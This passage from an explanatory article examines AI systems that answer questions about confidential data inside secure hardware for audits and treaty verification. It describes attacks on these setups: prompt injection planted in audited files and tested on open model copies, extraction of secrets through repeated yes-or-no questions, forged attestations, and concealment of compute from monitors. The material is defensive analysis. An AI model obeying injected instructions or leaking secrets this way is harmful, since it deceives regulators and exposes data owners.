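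More attacks followed in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a small board that someone can install in minutes and that makes the computer lose selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps memory confidential but does not verify that it is current. On Intel's TDX system, this let an attacker forge attestations.

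Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) is a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP system that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both in November.

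A genuine attestation can still mislead a client. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research showing that an attacker can let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

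Who suffers from a broken TEE depends on who runs the server. If a cloud company hosts the LSS, the owner's secrets are at risk. If a company under investigation for bribery hosts it in its own building, the regulator is at risk of being deceived, because the company would have all the time and physical access it needed to replace the model with one that always answers "no" and forge the attestation. A TEE still makes cheating harder, and a data centre that neither side controls would make it harder still, but both sides would again be relying on the people who guard the building.

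Full attestation works best with an open model, whose weights (the numbers that define it) anyone can download, because both sides can then inspect what they are agreeing to. But Shumailov and colleagues note that openness also helps attackers, who can develop hostile inputs on their own copies. An attacker could test a million phrasings this way and submit only the successful one to the LSS. No conversation limit would stop him, and the log would contain a single question. A closed model prevents this practice, but the parties must then trust its developer. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could examine the private components of a system for both sides, and they describe this as a soft guarantee.

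For now, open models may also be worse at keeping secrets. Kimi K3, an open model, leaked in 88.4 or 92.5 per cent of the tasks set by Guo and colleagues, depending on the framework.

### Answers that add up

Suppose a client knows that someone's salary is a whole number of dollars below 1,048,576. He first asks whether it is at least 524,288, and each question halves the remaining range. After 20 yes-or-no answers he has the exact figure, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. The same method can single out one person, document or location among a million. The client could ask all 20 questions in a week by asking one in each of MyOracle's three daily conversations, and a model that considered each question alone might not flag any of them.

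An output limit caps how fast a model can leak secrets, however badly it behaves. A channel that carries one bit a week needs at least 256 weeks, or almost five years, to transmit a 256-bit encryption key. The cap holds even if the client has taken complete control of the model, as long as the host has not removed the limit and nothing escapes through side channels.

How much the limit protects depends on its unit. Gooen would allow each person 20 lines per day. A 256-bit key written in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) is 64 characters long and fits on one line, so one client could collect 20 such keys a day. The limit would therefore stop someone from copying an archive but would not protect a password.

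Refusals can also reveal information. If the system can answer "yes", "no" or "I can't discuss that", each reply carries up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and 13 well-chosen questions could distinguish more than a million possibilities. Clients can also pool their answers. Under Gooen's figures, five people working together could use the whole system's daily allowance of 100 lines.

In practice, models give away more as a conversation goes on. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of open models that talked to each other about tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, each holding one person's private details. Leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six. Models that shared more of the details the task required also tended to leak more unnecessary ones. The models were fairly small, so the rates may not hold for the strongest ones,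 but the result supports Gooen's preference for short conversations.

Counting bits also doesn't account for what the client already knows. Staab and colleagues give the example of an agent writing to a hospital that a person owed money. The agent replaced the person's diagnosis with "medical hardship", but the hospital could look up the diagnosis in its own records.

An output limit cannot protect a secret that fits in a single bit. If an employer asks whether a job applicant has ever had cancer, the answer "yes" is only one bit, but it may lose her the job. A limit strict enough to block that answer would also block a harmless "yes" about her holiday dates, so the owner has to forbid the cancer question in advance or rely on the model to recognise it.

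## Use in audits and agreements, and who would gain

Gooen's list of possible uses has 25 headings. An LSS could tell two people about their attraction to each other only if it is mutual, or warn an Airbnb host that a guest is damaging the flat without sharing any footage. It could confirm that a suspect was away from a crime scene without revealing where he was, check how a farm treats its animals, or pass an outgoing president's lessons on to a successor. Gooen noted that other tools might also serve many of these uses. Audits and agreements between rivals would be demanding tests of an LSS, because one side may gain a great deal by deceiving the model.

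### An auditor limited to yes or no

Shumailov and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises about customers' data, such as never storing passwords unencrypted. The company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model that can read the company's code and database but can't change anything. It can output only "YES" (the company mishandles personal data) or "NO". Both sides receive a notice if the answer is "YES".

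Even this simple design needs careful wording. The sample prompt tells the model to output "YES" only if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a breach. A model that always answered "NO" would comply with the literal instruction. Silence could also mean that the system had crashed, so a signed "NO" after every check would be safer. A regulator can hardly fine a company based on a single "YES", and the company can't answer an accusation that gives no details.

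*Auditor in a box*, an open-source prototype from 2026, adds procedures for agreeing on the question and disputing the answer. Both sides sign a plan in which each step is either code, which they approve word for word, or a call to a named open model with written rules. The program runs in a TEE. In the worked example, a woman uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask what percentage of the conversations concerned work. A model first compares the company's question with a published policy and rejects anything outside it. Another step sorts the conversations, and ordinary code then checks the result for personal information and enforces a minimum group size of three. After a last check against the policy, the company receives only the totals.

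Checking the question matters because the same software could search for almost anything. The developers point out that a monitor that looks for people making biological weapons differs from one that looks for people with certain political views only in its written description, which users normally can't see.

The developers also propose a use for customers who don't want an AI company to keep their conversations. If the company keeps none, it can check each request only on its own, so it may miss a series of harmless-looking questions that are dangerous together. Under the proposal, the company would store the conversations encrypted with a key that only the TEE holds, so the company couldn't read them. The TEE would run only the searches that the signed plan allows. Customers would have less protection than if the conversations were deleted, because an attacker who broke the TEE might be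 able to read everything stored.

### Mistakes and cheating

A party that the model wrongly flags can appeal within a set time, either by correcting the data, such as a typing error that caused the flag, or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear it. For example, if the model mistook an internal product name for a public figure, the party could propose a question about the product. The program evaluates the appeal inside the TEE and records the outcome in a public ledger, so others could see if a party kept submitting small changes until one worked.

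The developers believe appeals can resolve almost any dispute, because a wrong accusation implies that evidence of innocence exists somewhere. But the accused company may not have that evidence, and the model may misread it for the same reason it raised the flag. Appeals also won't catch a guilty company that the model wrongly clears, because the company won't complain and the regulator won't know. The developers would therefore make the model quick to raise flags, which would leave innocent companies with more work.

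A company can also hide instructions to the model in its own files and, if the model is open, test them on a private copy first. *Auditor in a box* proposes choosing at random among several models, so that the same instructions would have to fool all of them. Each side could add its own secret detector, and a company caught cheating could face a lawsuit. A commenter on LessWrong suggested using five closed models from five countries, with a gate that passes on only the majority's answer, so that at least three models would have to collude to leak anything.

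*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) relies mainly on deterrence. Before the audit, the company gives the auditing program a list of its files with a hash of each. Changing a file afterwards would end the audit, so any hidden instructions must be in the files before the list is made. The company and the program both sign a running record of what the model reads. The company keeps this record, and the regulator has only a copy that it cannot open without the company's key. Evidence of cheating would exist, but a court might have to force the company to produce it.

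The model in Rowstron's system can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that nobody could extract a 256-bit key this way, but that holds only for a single session. Four sessions could leak 320 bits, so the company must also limit how many sessions the regulator gets.

Some proposed audits would release more information. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a model in a TEE that inspects an AI agent's secret code for weaknesses and gives the agent a reputation score. A score from 0 to 100 would be more useful to a customer than a yes or no, but it could reveal up to 6.7 bits about the code instead of one.

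### How consistent the verdicts are

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science projects, which he treated as private. A second model, acting for the person who wanted the audit, broke five broad questions into true-or-false ones and combined the answers into a verdict. When the model was given the right research paper for each project, its verdict was that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases. Rowstron looked at the other three and thought the system was probably right. When the model was given a randomly chosen wrong paper, its verdict was "no" all 21 times, which was correct.

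The system was less consistent on three questions about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The code was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed. On cryptography, the question closest to the regulator's, 8 of the 21 answers changed, four of them from "no" to "yes". The second model may have planned different questions because it had read a different paper, but a company facing a fine would still have reason to worry about the inconsistency.

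A coding assistant with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers from the first run. In one project, the auditor reported insecure homemade cryptography, but the assistant found none. In another, the auditor called the code complete, although the source files contained no working program. The assistant was also an AI system, so these disagreements don't prove which was right.

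Neither prototype has been shown to keep secrets from a determined opponent. Rowstron emulated the TEE and sent the files to Google's Gemini model outside it. *Auditor in a box* runs in a real TEE, but its demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and see both sides' data. Its developers acknowledge that no real adversary has tried to break it.

### Agreements between rivals

Gooen's LSS for rival states would use both sides' secrets to estimate each side's chances in a conflict. This might prevent some wars, because a state that learned its chances were much worse than it had thought might settle instead of fighting. Other systems could confirm that a state was not planning an attack, or use classified data to check that it was complying with an arms control treaty.

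The estimate could reveal the private information used to make it. Suppose the LSS calculated country A's chance of winning as its share of the two countries' combined forces. If A has 100 units and learns that its chance is 40 per cent, it can work out that country B has 150, because 100/(100 + 150) = 0.4. A real assessment would depend on much more than one number, but a precise answer would still help A narrow down B's strength. Telling A only that its own estimate was far too high would protect B better.

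B also has a reason to lie. If B actually has 50 units, A's chance of winning is 67 per cent. By submitting false records that show 150 units, B can persuade A that A would probably lose, and the bluff is more convincing because it comes through the LSS.

Checking that a state plans no attack is harder. Armed forces prepare plans for wars they don't intend to fight, so the model would have to infer intentions from documents. A leader could keep a decision to attack out of the files or make it after the check. Arms control is more promising because many treaties limit things inspectors can count.

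Eric Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* describes controls that could limit what an inspecting state learns. A query budget caps the number of questions, and filters block certain subjects. Time windows can delay the release of militarily useful information while allowing later review. Sensitive requests can require approval from several key-holders. None of these controls requires a language model. Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites, with limits on their frequency and nature, and exposed the contents of missile silos to satellites. Those inspectors and satellites observed the sites directly, whereas an LSS would usually read records that the inspected state had supplied.

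Researchers have recently designed similar checks for treaties that would restrict AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs special hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified data centre for private checks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated part of the process, showing how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks TEE-based computing is probably good enough for commercial secrets, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

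*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, avoids relying on TEEs because rival states would not trust each other's chips. It works as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables of a data centre make hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state.
2. The state that owns the data centre keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspecting state picks hashes at random, and the owner must enter the matching traffic into a sealed facility on its own site.
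4. Computers there check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the AI computation. Language models called inspector agents can judge whether its purpose was forbidden.
5. A minimal verdict leaves the facility only if computers trusted by each state and by a third party agree on it.

Relatively few random checks can catch a persistent cheat. If 1 per cent of computations break the rules, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the inspector agents detect only half of the violations they check, the chance of catching one falls to about 78 per cent.

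False alarms may be a bigger problem. The draft projects millions of checks a day, so even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce thousands of false alarms daily. A state that had cheated could dismiss a true alarm as another mistake. The draft calls for testing to identify the usual causes of false alarms and for an agreed procedure to investigate them, but leaves that procedure for later.

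Nuclear inspectors have faced a simpler version of this task. Two systems that the draft cites, CIVET and TRIS, analyse radiation from warheads without showing inspectors the sensitive measurements. CIVET gives them only a go or no-go result. According to the draft, three decades of work to build electronics that both sides could trust succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and a computer running a language model is far more complicated.

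### Evidence that nobody hands over

All these systems can check only the data they receive. Hashes made at the source stop a state from altering its records later, but they don't cover traffic that never passed through the device. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes a positive commitment, which proves that something happened, from a negative commitment, which proves that nothing else did. For example, a company can prove that it ran an approved search on its customers' data and still run a forbidden one on another machine.

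Incriminating answers from an LSS are more convincing than reassuring ones. If an LSS finds a bribe in a company's email archive, the regulator has little reason to think the company forged evidence against itself. If the LSS finds nothing, the evidence may be elsewhere.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calculates the effect of a small omission. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its owner conceals the use of 1 per cent of them. The 100 hidden processors would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, and in about 116 days they would reach 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI). Attestation alone would not reveal them. The owner could also run a second program in a separate TEE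 on the same machine, and neither program could see the other.

Treaties on AI concern chips and electricity, which outsiders can measure, whereas a bribe agreed over dinner leaves no such trace. Gloria Z suggests comparing a data centre's declared work with its power use and network traffic, and using random challenges to verify what its processors hold in memory. The LessWrong commenter also suggested letting the auditing program query a data centre directly instead of accepting files from each party. That would make it harder to leave out awkward records, but the program would still miss any computer it couldn't access.

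*Auditor in a box* relies on recurring human inspection to fill the gap. It cites a precedent in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, placed a tester inside Anthropic. An inspector with broad access could decide which questions to ask and set up automatic checks that release perhaps one bit a week. She would return periodically to confirm that the checks still covered the company's real operations and to look for new questions.

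Governments have plenty of experience with inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. But human inspection gives up part of what an LSS was meant to achieve, because the inspector again sees confidential material and must be trusted, and the company may cheat between her visits. The LSS still helps by making those visits less frequent.

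The alternative is near-total monitoring, which Gooen thought complete assurance might require. He added that AI systems would then have to oversee people, which anyone worried about an AI takeover might not want to make possible.

### Who would gain

Gooen guessed that LSSs would make institutions more accountable and reduce the abuse of data. He also expected them to make surveillance cheaper and more useful, and therefore much more common. An LSS could watch police officers for bribery and report only likely crimes, or show that a surveillance agency had followed its rules.

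Drexler sketches a similar system for detecting terrorist plots. AI programs search a wide range of data but report only specific threats, and human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. Investigators with strong evidence can get more information, much as they could with a subpoena. Drexler intends these limits to rule out mass surveillance. But the system would already have access to the data, so a later government could widen the search by rewriting a few sentences of instructions. Requiring several key-holders to approve the change would help only if some of them were willing to refuse.

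LSSs could help whistleblowers, but Gooen assumed that whistleblowing would become harder on balance. A soldier with evidence of a war crime could give a journalist an LSS that confirmed the main facts and withheld operational details. Gooen thought that handing it over once would be safer than staying in contact with the journalist. However, employers could use the same technology to search staff messages for signs of a leak, and they would usually have more data and money than whistleblowers.

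Companies might also use automation to avoid blame. Gooen suggested that executives could hand decisions to software they were confident would break the law, for example by colluding with competitors. An LSS that searched the executives' messages would then correctly report that they had never discussed breaking the law. But software leaves instructions and logs that a private conversation does not, so an audit that covered the software might find more evidence than investigators can now.

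Gooen expected democracies to use LSSs for accountability because power there is divided. A corrupt senator harms her whole party, he argued, so her colleagues have a reason to insist on monitoring. They also have a reason to keep a scandal quiet, and that reason may be stronger just before an election. An autocrat could impose LSSs on his officials but ban any use that might expose him. His government might become less corrupt and more secure as a result.

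Ordinary people would find it harder to decline. Gooen pointed out that if everyone except a murderer proved their innocence, the murderer would stand out. Suppose that one of 100 people is guilty and there is no other evidence, so each has a 1 per cent chance of being the culprit. If 90 innocent people clear themselves, the chance rises to 10 per cent for each of the remaining ten. If 98 do, it rises to 50 per cent for each of the last two. The innocent one may have refused because her records would reveal an illness or an affair. A court could refuse to treat her silence as evidence, but an employer or a partner might hold it against her. Gooen's list of uses for an LSS includes checking whether a partner has been faithful.
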